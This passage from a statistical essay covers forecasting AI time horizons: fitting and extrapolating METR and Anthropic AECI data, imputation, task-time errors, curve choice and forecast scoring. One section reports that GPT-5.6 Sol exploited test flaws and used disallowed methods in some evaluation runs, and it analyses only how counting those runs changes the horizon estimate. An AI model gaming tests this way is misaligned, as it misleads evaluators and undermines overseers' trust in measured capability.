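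The choice of breakpoint matters just as much. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the breakpoint, the slope ratio is 1.86 and the period is 4.4 months, which amounts to 8.2 months of progress at the old pace. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.9 hours, so the same method would give a horizon of about 32 hours for Mythos Preview.

Donahue made a third prediction without using Anthropic's index. It used developers' published benchmark scores, combined by Ho and colleagues' method, and a line fitted to 14 models released since o1. The result was about 16 hours at 50% success and 2.7 hours at 80%.

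| Prediction for Mythos Preview | Data | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* | AECI values from the plot | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |
| *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* | Steepest AECI slope ratio | 87 hours | none |
| Donahue | Developers' published scores | 16 hours | 2.7 hours |

Donahue's figure is low partly because the fitted line gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of only about 9 hours, although METR measured 12 and that result was part of the fit. If Donahue had applied the same growth to the measured 12 hours, the prediction would have been about 22 hours. The figure may also be low because Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on several public benchmarks, such as 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, so these tests could show only part of its lead. Anthropic's index could have the opposite bias if the company trains its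 models with its internal benchmarks in mind.

All these predictions extend a curve beyond the models used to fit it, so they depend heavily on the curve's shape. Donahue tried six kinds of curve on the full set of 19 models. All fitted well, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9, but their predictions for Mythos Preview ranged from 7.7 to 27.1 hours. The usual accuracy test, which leaves out one model at a time and predicts it from the others, doesn't reveal this problem. Donahue found a typical error of only 9% for the 14 newer models, but most of these have both weaker and stronger neighbours in the data. Predicting each model only from earlier ones would be a more realistic test.

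The last measured point, Opus 4.6, is also the least certain. A different value within METR's interval would tilt the line in the region used for the prediction.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also takes Mythos Preview's results on Anthropic's research tasks as a sign that its 50% horizon was above 40 hours. The model passed Anthropic's 40-hour threshold on two of three tasks. But Opus 4.6 had also passed the threshold on one of them, which involved speeding up a piece of code, when Anthropic gave it experimental software. Opus 4.6's horizon on METR's much broader set of tasks was 12 hours.

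### What METR measured

In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of the early version of Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes.

The statistician's prediction of 5.5 hours and Donahue's of 2.7 are both for the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic launched on 7 April, and both are based on that version's scores. METR tested a version from February or March, so its 80% result, though closer to Donahue's prediction, is not a direct test of either. According to the statistician's follow-up, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, some readers overlooked the difference in versions and concluded that Mythos Preview was a smaller advance than expected.

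The versions may differ a lot, since UK AISI found a substantial gap between them on some cybersecurity tests. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, the launch version was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5, which was about 3 months ahead. If the launch version had the same four-month lead over the early one on METR's software tasks, its 80% horizon would be roughly twice as long, or about 6 hours. That is slightly above the statistician's prediction and more than twice Donahue's. Nobody knows whether the gap in software engineering is that large, so we can't tell from the result which prediction was better.

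The 50% result would have been inconclusive even for the right version. METR's longest task takes people 30 hours, and very few take more than 16, so the suite could not have distinguished a horizon of 40 hours from one of 87. The 87-hour prediction is outside METR's interval, but that interval is for the weaker version and lies in a range where METR considers its measurements unreliable. The statistician had pointed out in advance that these tasks could check only the 80% prediction. As of September, METR's page still had no result for the launch version.

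### What later system cards add

For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic gave AECI values in the text for the first time since introducing the index: 155.5 for Opus 4.8, 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview. It had calculated them from 11 evaluations instead of the 25 it had used at earlier launches. The statistician had Claude extract the data from the new plot, then refitted the line. The predictions for Mythos Preview fell from 40.3 to 33.8 hours at 50% success and from 5.5 to 4.6 hours at 80%, although the model had not changed.

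In June, Anthropic gave no AECI value for Claude Mythos 5 and said only that it was modestly above Mythos Preview. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives Opus 5 a value of 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3), based on 40 benchmarks, and Mythos 5 a value of 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4), based on 67. Anthropic says it ran these evaluations on an earlier snapshot of Opus 5, which it considers representative of the final model.

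These values suggest that the jump in April was not the start of a faster trend. At the steepest slope, 67 points a year, the index would have risen by about 11 points between Mythos Preview in April and Mythos 5 in June, but the published values are only 3 points apart. They come from different versions of the index, but Anthropic also concluded that progress had not accelerated further.

Anthropic refits the whole index each time it adds models, so the values for older models also change. Anthropic says these changes are well within the error bars, but a 2-point change alters a predicted horizon by about 45%. An analyst should fit the line and make the prediction with values from a single system card, and record the card, the number of benchmarks it used and the version of the model Anthropic tested.

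Outsiders still can't refit the index, because Anthropic doesn't publish the internal scores behind it, but the intervals do show how imprecise these predictions are. The interval for Opus 5 spans 9.3 points. If the line from the Opus 4.8 card still held, that would be about two and a half doublings of the predicted horizon, so the upper end would be nearly six times the lower end, before allowing for error in the line.

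## Carrying the assumptions into the trend

If an analyst fills in a missing horizon, plots it with the measured ones and fits a line through all of them, the trend looks more certain than it is. The fitting software receives only a number, so it treats the filled-in value as one more measurement.

Suppose an analyst has measured horizons for five models released six months apart, and fills in horizons for the next two releases by reading them off the fitted line. Refitting doesn't move the line, because the new points lie exactly on it. But the standard error of the growth rate falls by 54%, and its 95% confidence interval shrinks by 63%, although the analyst has learned nothing about either new model.

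A horizon estimated from a model's other scores contains some information, so the analyst can keep it. But the calculation has to include the uncertainty in the assumption behind the estimate.

### Combining several filled-in values

The statistician Donald Rubin developed a method for this, called multiple imputation, for surveys in which some people leave questions unanswered. The analyst fills in the missing value several times, each time under a different plausible assumption, and repeats the whole calculation for each version. With $m$ versions, the variance of the combined estimate is

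$$T = \bar{W} + \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)B$$

$\bar{W}$ is the average of the versions' squared standard errors, which measures chance error. $B$ is the variance of the $m$ estimates around their mean, which measures how much the assumption matters. The $1/m$ term adjusts for having tried only a few versions.

On the toy benchmark, an overall score of 90% converts to a horizon of about 7, 14 or 40 hours, depending on whether β is 1.0, 0.6 or 0.4. Horizons grow by doubling, so the calculation uses their base-2 logarithms, which are 2.81, 3.81 and 5.32. The mean is 3.98, or 16 hours, and $B$ is 1.60. If each horizon has a standard error of half a doubling, $\bar{W}$ is 0.25 and

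$$T = 0.25 + \tfrac{4}{3} \times 1.60 = 2.39$$

The standard error is the square root of this, about 1.55 doublings. One standard error in each direction gives a range of 5 to 46 hours. An analyst who used only the middle value of β would have reported 10 to 20 hours.

The assumption accounts for about 90% of the variance, so testing the model on more tasks would hardly reduce the standard error. Even with no chance error, it would be 1.46 doublings.

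The rule treats the three values of β as random draws from a distribution of plausible values, which the analyst must justify. With a narrower set of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the horizons would be about 21, 14 and 11 hours, and the total standard error would be only 0.76 doublings. The published horizons of six models on METR's suite implied values between 0.41 and 0.71, so this set is slightly too narrow even for that suite. LiveCodeBench implied a β of about 1.4, which is outside both sets.

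Three versions are also too few for a reliable interval. With three, a 95% interval has to extend about 3.6 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96. It is better to write down a distribution for β, explain where it comes from and have a computer draw a hundred values from it.

To get a trend, the analyst fits the line once for each version and applies the rule to the growth rate. Suppose four models released at six-month intervals have measured horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, and a fifth, released six months after the fourth, has only the 90% score.

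| Assumed β | Filled-in horizon of the fifth model | Doubling time of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7 hours | 7.9 months |
| 0.6 | 14 hours | 6.2 months |
| 0.4 | 40 hours | 4.7 months |

If every horizon has a chance error of half a doubling, the combined doubling time is 6.0 months, with a range of 4.5 to 9.0 months at one standard error in each direction. Without the fifth model, the doubling time is also 6.0 months, but the range is narrower, at 4.9 to 7.7 months. Adding the fifth model makes the trend less certain because the fit gives its very uncertain horizon the same weight as the measured ones. Weighting each point by its precision would solve this, but the fifth model would then reduce the standard error by only about 6%.

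There is little reason to fill the gap in this example. Filling a gap is more worthwhile when dropping the model would bias the trend, for instance if developers withhold their weakest results. The gap's position also matters, because if the missing model had been in the middle of the period, its horizon would have affected the height of the line but not the doubling time.

### Shared and separate errors

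Some errors, such as luck on a particular set of runs, affect only one model's horizon. Others, such as an incorrect human time recorded for a task, affect every model's horizon because all the models attempt the same tasks.

Separate errors tend to cancel as the analyst adds models. If ten models each have a separate error of half a doubling, the average height of the trend has a standard error of 0.16 doublings. A shared error of half a doubling stays the same size however many models there are.

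In multiple imputation, the analyst should therefore draw a shared quantity once per version and use it for every model, but draw a separate quantity for each model individually. If an analyst converts ten overall scores from one benchmark, for example, the guessed task lengths are shared, and β is partly shared because each model's value varies around an average for the benchmark. Drawing a shared quantity separately for each model makes the height of the trend look too certain. If the error is a constant factor, doing so also makes the growth rate look too uncertain.

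Statistics for the same model can also share errors. METR (2026) explained in January that the 80% horizon isn't fully independent of the 50% horizon, because both come from a curve with only two parameters. A model that improves on the tasks it passes 20% of the time can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. Checking a forecast against both horizons therefore provides less evidence than two independent checks would.

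Runs in the same batch might also share errors. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) tested this on METR's public records by comparing pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches. On TH1.1, both runs succeeded less often in same-batch pairs, by 3.7 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from 18 points lower to 9 points higher. The test found no sign of shared errors, but it could easily have missed moderate ones.

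### Why some shared errors leave the doubling time alone

Suppose the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with $h$ the horizon, $t$ the release date and $d$ the doubling time:

$$\log_2 h = a + \frac{t}{d}$$

If every task really takes people $c$ times as long as recorded, every horizon has to be multiplied by $c$. This adds $\log_2 c$ to the right-hand side, which moves the line up or down without changing $d$.

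An error of a factor of $c$ shifts the date at which the trend reaches a fixed horizon by $d \log_2 c$, where $d$ is the doubling time. If $d$ is 129 days, an error of a factor of two moves the date by 129 days, and a factor of ten moves it by only about 14 months.

It is different if the error grows with the length of the task. Suppose a task recorded as taking $x$ minutes really takes $k x^{\gamma}$ minutes. The horizons change in the same way, so the line becomes

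$$\log_2 h = \log_2 k + \gamma a + \frac{\gamma t}{d}$$

and the doubling time becomes $d/\gamma$. With $k = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, one-minute tasks have the right length, but tasks recorded as 16 hours really take only 8. A model with a recorded horizon of 16 hours then has a true one of 8 hours, and a doubling time of 129 days becomes 143.

Errors of this kind are a reasonable worry for METR's suite because, as Cotra notes, the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. In a comment on *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistician who works with METR estimated that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them.

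### Testing the human task times

METR's per-item results are public, so other researchers can refit the horizons with different human completion times and measure how much an error in those times would matter.

In its March 2026 analysis of its own modelling choices, METR estimated how noisy the task times are by comparing the times of people who had completed the same task, and researchers' estimates with how long people later took. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are therefore probably too long, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its recorded time is too high.

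METR tried two corrections. It first capped every task at eight hours, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%. It then used SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). It made 200 datasets at each of several levels of extra noise in the task lengths and refitted the horizons. It then extrapolated backwards from how the horizon changed as noise increased to estimate the horizon with no noise.

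SIMEX reduced the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but made little difference for models before Claude Opus 4.5. The noise therefore affects the trend as well as the newest horizon. Opus 4.6 came out about ten months after o3, which had a horizon of 2 hours, and the correction reduces the growth between them from 2.6 doublings to 1.9.

But that correction is very uncertain. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes increased it by 150%. METR could not rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60% for the leading models.

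In estimating human times, ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis allowed for tasks that few people had attempted, tasks nobody had completed and attempts that failed. METR averages only successful attempts, but people who give up would probably have needed longer than those who finish.

| Change to the human times | Effect |
|---|---|
| Including their uncertainty | Confidence intervals of the horizons widen by 14% |
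| Shifting all times by the typical spread between people | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3, up or down |
| Counting failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28 to 47% |
| Any variation tested | Doubling times change by less than 10% |

Independent errors combine by adding their squares, so the error from the human times has to be about 55% as large as all the other errors together to widen the interval by just 14%.

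Counting failed attempts lengthens horizons, while METR's correction for noise shortens those of the newest models. An analyst who applied only one of these adjustments to the newest horizon would miss the partial offset from the other. The doubling time is much less sensitive to them. Even if counting failed attempts raised the oldest model's horizon by 28% and the newest one's by 47%, the whole trend would gain only 0.2 of a doubling. At a doubling time of 129 days, the shift by a factor of 2.3 would move a forecast date by about five months.

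Stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would create a bias that grows with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test for this. Suppose the people who attempted 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as typical professionals, while those who attempted one-minute tasks were typical. A typical professional would need 32 hours for the long tasks, so $\gamma$ would be about 1.1 and a doubling time of 129 days would really be 117 days. That change is close to the largest in any of the variations ErnestScribbler could test.

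### Testing the success curve

Even with perfect human times, the horizon depends on the curve that relates task length to success. METR's penalty on steep slopes in this curve affected strong and weak models in opposite directions, so the trend made progress look slightly too fast. In March 2026, METR removed the effect by making the penalty 10,000 times weaker relative to the data.

The correction is up to 20%, or a third of a doubling. This is small compared with the seven or eight doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, but it matters more to an analyst measuring a speed-up over the last few models.

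METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. One caps success at 99.5%, so that a few failures on trivial tasks no longer flatten the whole curve. Another uses a simple moving average of success rates. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Estimates for most other models varied less. The alternatives mostly shortened recent 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and lengthened 80% horizons, by up to 100%.

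An analyst can't work out the combined effect of such changes from their separate effects. Giving every model the same β lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by about 30%, and correcting METR's usual curve for noise lowers it by 36%. Applying one reduction after the other would give 5.3 hours, but when METR made both changes together, the horizon was 7 hours 51 minutes. The changes overlap because noisy task lengths are one reason the fitted curves are shallow. Combining assumptions therefore requires varying them together and refitting the curves each time.

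The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of curve. When METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the fall came from the few RE-Bench tasks, machine-learning research problems on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction, and its published intervals already include this uncertainty.

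In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between task difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. They fitted it to data on 228 tasks and 26 models. In one version of their analysis, tasks of the same length could also differ in difficulty.

To cross-validate, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They scored the predictions with four accuracy measures and weighted the tasks in three ways, which gave 12 comparisons. Both of their methods beat the straight line in all 12.

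Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves almost coincide. This error therefore bends the middle of the trend but has little effect on its newest end. The bend barely changes a doubling time calculated from 2019 to 2026, but it does affect one that starts with the GPT-4 generation.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities directly, without converting them to human time. The rescaled abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.996, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's plot may therefore be a good record of ability even where its units of time are misleading. This supports using the plot to judge whether progress has continued at the same pace, but a forecast of a specific horizon also depends on the units. METR's tasks stop at 30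 hours, so a forecast of a 167-hour horizon also assumes that the relation between human time and difficulty stays straight beyond that length, and nobody knows whether it does.

### Testing the shape of the trend

A forecast also depends on the growth curve the analyst extends into the future. Jonas Moss tested this choice in February 2026 in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. Moss used a Bayesian version of item response theory to jointly estimate task difficulties, model abilities and the growth of ability over time, instead of fitting a line to horizons estimated beforehand.

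Moss fitted four growth curves to the TH1.1 data. A straight line assumes a constant doubling time, estimated at 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. A quadratic curve speeds up. A power law can speed up or slow down, and it sped up when fitted to these data. The fourth curve levels off at a maximum ability. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different dates for reaching long 50% horizons.

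| Growth curve | One month of work | 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

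Each interval holds only if its curve is right, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve to use. We can use Rubin's rule to estimate roughly how much that uncertainty adds. If we treat the three curves that reach one month as equally plausible, the combined standard error of the date they reach it is about 7.6 months, compared with 3.6 for the straight line alone. For 125 years, it is about 22 months, compared with 7. The choice of curve contributes about two thirds of the variance at one month and three quarters at 125 years.

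Even these figures leave out the curve that levels off, because it gives no date to include in an average. An analyst who thinks the trend could level off has to report the probability of that separately. Moss adds that all the intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

A METR employee replied that METR has data going back to 2019, and expected most of the curves to fit the earlier models badly. Moss then refitted all four curves to the combined data. They still fitted about equally well, but the data now had a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed closely.

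Korenblit addressed both problems in a follow-up that allowed for errors in the human times and added a line with a break. The break fell in early 2024, after which ability grew more than seven times as fast. The broken line received 64% of the weight when compared with the straight line, but Korenblit noted that the two fitted almost equally well. The results changed little when Korenblit assumed larger errors in the estimated human times.

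The disagreement between the curves matters less for forecasts close to the data. A six-month forecast can rely on the recent doubling time, with some allowance for a change of pace. More precise measurements of today's models would only slightly reduce the uncertainty in a forecast of horizons many doublings away.

### Linking one task suite to the next

Trends that cover several years often combine results from different versions of a benchmark. To do this properly, the analyst needs models that were measured on both versions. Costa, who found how few systems have both a horizon and a compute estimate, used seven models to link TH1.0 to TH1.1 by fitting

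$$\log_2 h_{\text{new}} = \alpha + b \log_2 h_{\text{old}}$$

If $b$ were 1, changing suites would multiply every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. Costa estimated $b$ at 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390, so a doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Dividing METR's doubling time of 165 days on TH1.0 by 1.206 gives 137 days on TH1.1, close to the 131 days that METR measured. The change of tasks could therefore explain most of the apparent speed-up. But across Costa's interval, the converted doubling time ranges from 119 to 162 days.

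Seven models are too few to settle whether $b$ differs from 1. Costa calculated that the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size, reached 80% only for a difference of about 0.25 and was 63% for the difference observed. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 31 models, assuming they were as noisy and as widely spread as these seven.

When power is low, a result that reaches significance tends to overstate the effect, because a smaller estimate would have missed the threshold. But Costa's method treats the old horizons as exact, which usually makes a fitted slope too shallow. Leaving out one model at a time gave values of $b$ between 1.126 and 1.275, so no single model is responsible for the result. The choice of models still matters, because a fit to only GPT-5, whose horizon rose between the suites, and the GPT-4 version whose horizon fell would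 give a slope of 1.47.

The two suites also share errors. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, they have 155 tasks and 1,707 runs in common. If a shared task happens to be easy for AI models, it lengthens horizons on both suites. Finding the same trend on TH1.0 and TH1.1 is therefore weaker confirmation than finding it on two unrelated sets of tasks.

For benchmarks that report percentages, the link can depend on the scale. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.976 with log-odds, which suggests a simple shift, but 1.312 with raw percentages and 1.984 with their logarithms. The test based on log-odds had only 6% power at the difference observed, so its result is not good evidence that the shift is simple. Costa recommends choosing the common models in advance so that they cover the whole range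 of old scores and come from different model families.

An analyst who has to convert old horizons should draw one value of $b$ for each version of the calculation and apply it to every converted model, because an error in the link affects them all. The error also grows with distance from the models used to estimate the link. The uncertainty in $b$ alone adds a standard error of about 0.3 doublings at four doublings from their average, and far more for the oldest models. If the link passes through GPT-5's two horizons, GPT-2's horizon of two seconds on TH1.0 becomes 0.6 seconds on TH1.1, and values of $b$ within Costa's interval give anything from 0.1 to 2.6 seconds. It is safer to start a TH1.1 trend with the earliest model that METR tested on that suite.

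## Judging a forecast when the outcome is uncertain

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. An analyst may need more than a scoring rule to judge this forecast, because METR's measurements can be imprecise. Its recent results include wide intervals, a bound and, for one model, three estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20.

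### Scoring against a known outcome

Three percentiles don't determine the full distribution, so the analyst has to choose its shape. Horizons grow by doubling, so a natural choice is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the horizon follows a bell curve. On a bell curve, the 20th and 80th percentiles are 1.68 standard deviations apart. Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles, 15 and 40 hours, are 1.42 doublings apart, so the standard deviation is 0.84 doublings. With a median of 24 hours, the middle 95% of the distribution runs from 7.7 to 75 hours.

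One common way to score a distribution is the continuous ranked probability score:

$$\text{CRPS} = \text{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{E}|X - X'|$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, and $X$ and $X'$ are two independent random draws from the forecast, all expressed as base-2 logarithms. The score is in doublings, and lower is better. The first term is the forecast's average distance from the outcome. On its own, it would reward forecasters for naming a single value even when they were unsure. The second term corrects for this, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule, and Nguyen and Fithian used several such rules to compare their horizon estimates with METR's.

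A forecast's score means little unless it is compared with another forecast's score. For comparison, the table uses a single guess of 20 hours, roughly what Cotra got by extending the long-run trend. The score for a single guess is its distance from the outcome.

| Best horizon at year's end | Percentile of Cotra's forecast | Cotra's score | Score of a guess of 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 12th | 0.62 | 0.74 |
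| 16 hours | 24th | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 24 hours | 50th | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 40 hours | 81st | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 100 hours | 99th | 1.59 | 2.32 |

The single guess does better only if the outcome is between about 15 and 23 hours.

### Scoring against an interval or a bound

Before using a confidence interval, the analyst has to decide whether the forecast was about the model's true horizon or the number METR would publish. The interval matters only for the true horizon, because a published number is known exactly. Cotra seems to have meant the true horizon, since the March post warns against taking the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

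The simplest approach is to score every value in the interval and report the range of scores. If the outcome is between 20 and 80 hours, Cotra's score is between 0.20 and 1.27. The best score comes at 24 hours, inside the interval, so checking only the two ends would miss it.

The analyst can also average the score over a stated distribution for the outcome. For an estimate of 40 hours with a standard error of half a doubling, Cotra's average score is 0.52, compared with 0.44 if the 40 hours were exact. The extra 0.08 comes from uncertainty in the measurement, not from the forecast. Averaged scores are therefore useful for comparing forecasts of the same outcome, but not for comparing a forecast of a well-measured quantity with one of a badly measured quantity. The guess of 20 hours averages 1.01, so Cotra's forecast is still clearly better.

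A forecast has no worst possible score against a bound such as METR's "at least 16 hours" for the early Mythos Preview, because the true value could be anything above it. But the analyst can calculate how much of the forecast the bound rules out, which on the lognormal fit is only the lowest 24%. This assumes that the true horizon is definitely at least 16 hours. The lower end of METR's interval was 8.5 hours, and only 4% of the forecast is below that.

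The bound also provides only weak evidence for choosing between rival forecasts. A forecaster with a median of 100 hours and the same spread as Cotra would have given a result of at least 16 hours a probability of almost 100%, while Cotra gave it 76%. The result therefore favours the higher forecast by a factor of only 1.3. An exact measurement of 40 hours would have favoured Cotra's forecast by a factor of 2.3.

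### Three possible verdicts

To give a verdict as well as a score, the analyst can compare the range of possible outcomes with the middle 95% of the forecast.

- The forecast is *supported* if every possible outcome is inside the forecast's range.
- It is *contradicted* if every possible outcome is outside.
- It is *undecided* if some are inside and some outside.

With "at least 16 hours", Cotra's January forecast is undecided, because the outcome could be 30 hours or 300.

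An imprecise measurement can still contradict a forecast if the measurement error is smaller than the forecast's miss. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) looks back at arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and a comment in a LessWrong thread by tdko gives METR's interval as 1 to 4.5 hours. Even the top of that interval is well below 8 hours, so the result clearly contradicts the forecast.

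A very vague forecast can still be judged "supported". A forecast of 1 to 1,000 hours almost always would be, so the analyst should report the score next to the verdict. A forecast can stay "undecided" only because nobody has built a test hard enough to check it, so that verdict doesn't mean the forecast was half right.

### Cotra's forecast and METR's November results

By March, Cotra no longer believed the January forecast. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than 8 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably, with ten months of the year left. Cotra now guessed that the horizon on similar tasks would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, "if we could measure this". On the lognormal fit, the January forecast had implied a less than 1% chance of a horizon that long.

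Cotra doubted that METR could build suitable tasks in time, and wondered whether a time horizon would still make sense for tasks that long. Most projects of a month or more can be split among several people, but METR counts a project as a long task only if people can't easily divide it into independent parts. If few software projects over 100 hours qualify, the March guess may be impossible to check even with a large budget for new tasks.

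Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results on the new TH2 suite on 20 November. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The article doesn't give a reliability level or a confidence interval. If we read the result as a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it falls at the 81st percentile of the January forecast and well below the March guess. At the reported pace, the horizon would reach about 52 hours by 31 December, still inside January's 95% range and about half of 100 hours.

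The forecast that Cotra had given up on may turn out to be the better one, but that judgment relies on a measurement from a different suite of tasks. Cotra made the forecast on 14 January, two weeks before METR released TH1.1, and METR has changed the tasks twice since that date.

The change from TH1.0 to TH1.1 gives some idea of how much a new task suite can affect horizon estimates. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1.0, and most of the new values were inside the old confidence intervals. This is only mildly reassuring because the intervals were wide and GPT-5's estimated horizon still grew by a factor of 1.55. If TH2 differs from the older suites by the same factor in either direction, 40 hours on TH2 corresponds to between 26 and 62 hours on the older suites, and both ends of that range support the January forecast.

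The difference could easily be larger. Faisal reports that most human times in TH2 are estimates, and the suite contains more open-ended work. ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift TH1.1 horizons by a factor of 2.3. With a shift that large, the outcome could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, which extends beyond January's upper limit of 75. The open-ended tasks are also a problem for the March guess, which was about the sort of software tasks in the old suite. If models do worse on open-ended work, TH2 will understate their horizon on that sort of software task.

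A TH2 result can therefore settle the January forecast only if METR measures enough models on both suites to convert one scale to the other. TH1.1 can't settle it alone, because half of the forecast is above 24 hours and the suite has no tasks over 30 hours (METR, 2026). As of early December, the January forecast is unresolved, though the evidence leans towards it and against the March guess.

### Three estimates from one set of runs

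In some runs of METR's June 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the test or used methods that the task didn't allow. METR detected this more often than for any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. The runs were available, but there was no agreed way to count them, so METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

The table also gives the doubling time each estimate implies, measured from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and had a TH1.1 horizon of about 5 hours. The last column shows where each estimate would fall in Cotra's January forecast if Sol were still the best model at the end of the year.

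| Flagged runs | 50% horizon (95% interval) | Doubling time since Opus 4.5 | Percentile of Cotra's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 6.0 months | 10th |
| Dropped | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 1.8 months | 97th |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Less than about 1.2 months | Above the 99th |

METR's standard method counts the flagged runs as failures, which makes progress look slower than the recent pace of doubling about every four months. Dropping those runs makes progress look more than twice as fast as that pace. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

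In a flagged run, the model didn't solve the task properly, but it might have been able to. If it would have solved some of these tasks honestly had the shortcut been closed, counting the runs as failures makes the 11.3-hour estimate too low. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding the flaw, which can be much easier than doing the work. Dropping them left METR without data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

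The intervals for the first two treatments overlap between 13 and 40 hours. Both intervals come from the same runs, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first, and the analyst shouldn't treat the overlap as a narrower interval.

An analyst could also take a weighted average of the scores under the different treatments. Using 270 hours for the open-ended estimate, Cotra's average score would be about 1.6 doublings with equal weights and about 1.0 with weights of 70%, 20% and 10%. METR gives some reason to favour the low estimate. It believes that Sol is not far beyond other leading models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. But someone checking whether the trend has continued can't use the trend as a reason, because it would then help to select the data point that tests it.

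The estimated doubling time also depends on the starting model. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, so the standard method implies no growth if we start from that model. A single pair of models is a poor basis for estimating a doubling time, even when both measurements are good.

### How the 2025 forecasts were graded

Epoch AI reviewed the results of an AI Digest survey that asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Cotra came third out of 421 participants. The questions covered benchmark scores, OpenAI's risk ratings, company revenue and public opinion. Most of the questions had an answer by the end of the year, but not all of the answers were clear.

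| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Problem in grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | None reported |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | None reported |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | Starting score and outcome came from different evaluators |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | Outcome first recorded as 66.3%; tasks changed during the year |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | Based on one model and five of seven tasks |
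| Revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Starting figure partly out of date |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% | Depends on the months averaged |
| Rise in OpenAI's persuasion risk rating | 40% likely | None | OpenAI removed the category |

The RE-Bench forecast may have been too low, even though it nearly matched the recorded score of 1.13 (a score of 1 matches human experts). That score came from Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested. The recorded score is therefore closer to a lower bound on the best achievable score than to a measurement of it.

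For FrontierMath, participants saw a starting score of about 25% for o3, from OpenAI's tests. Epoch AI's tests, which decided the outcome, gave o3 a best score of 18.7%. Someone who correctly predicted the gain on one evaluator's scale would have been wrong on the other's.

The revision to OSWorld doubled the median forecaster's error, from 6.3 points to 12.6. Even the new figure is hard to interpret, because a July update changed most of the tasks and about a tenth of them rely on live web data.

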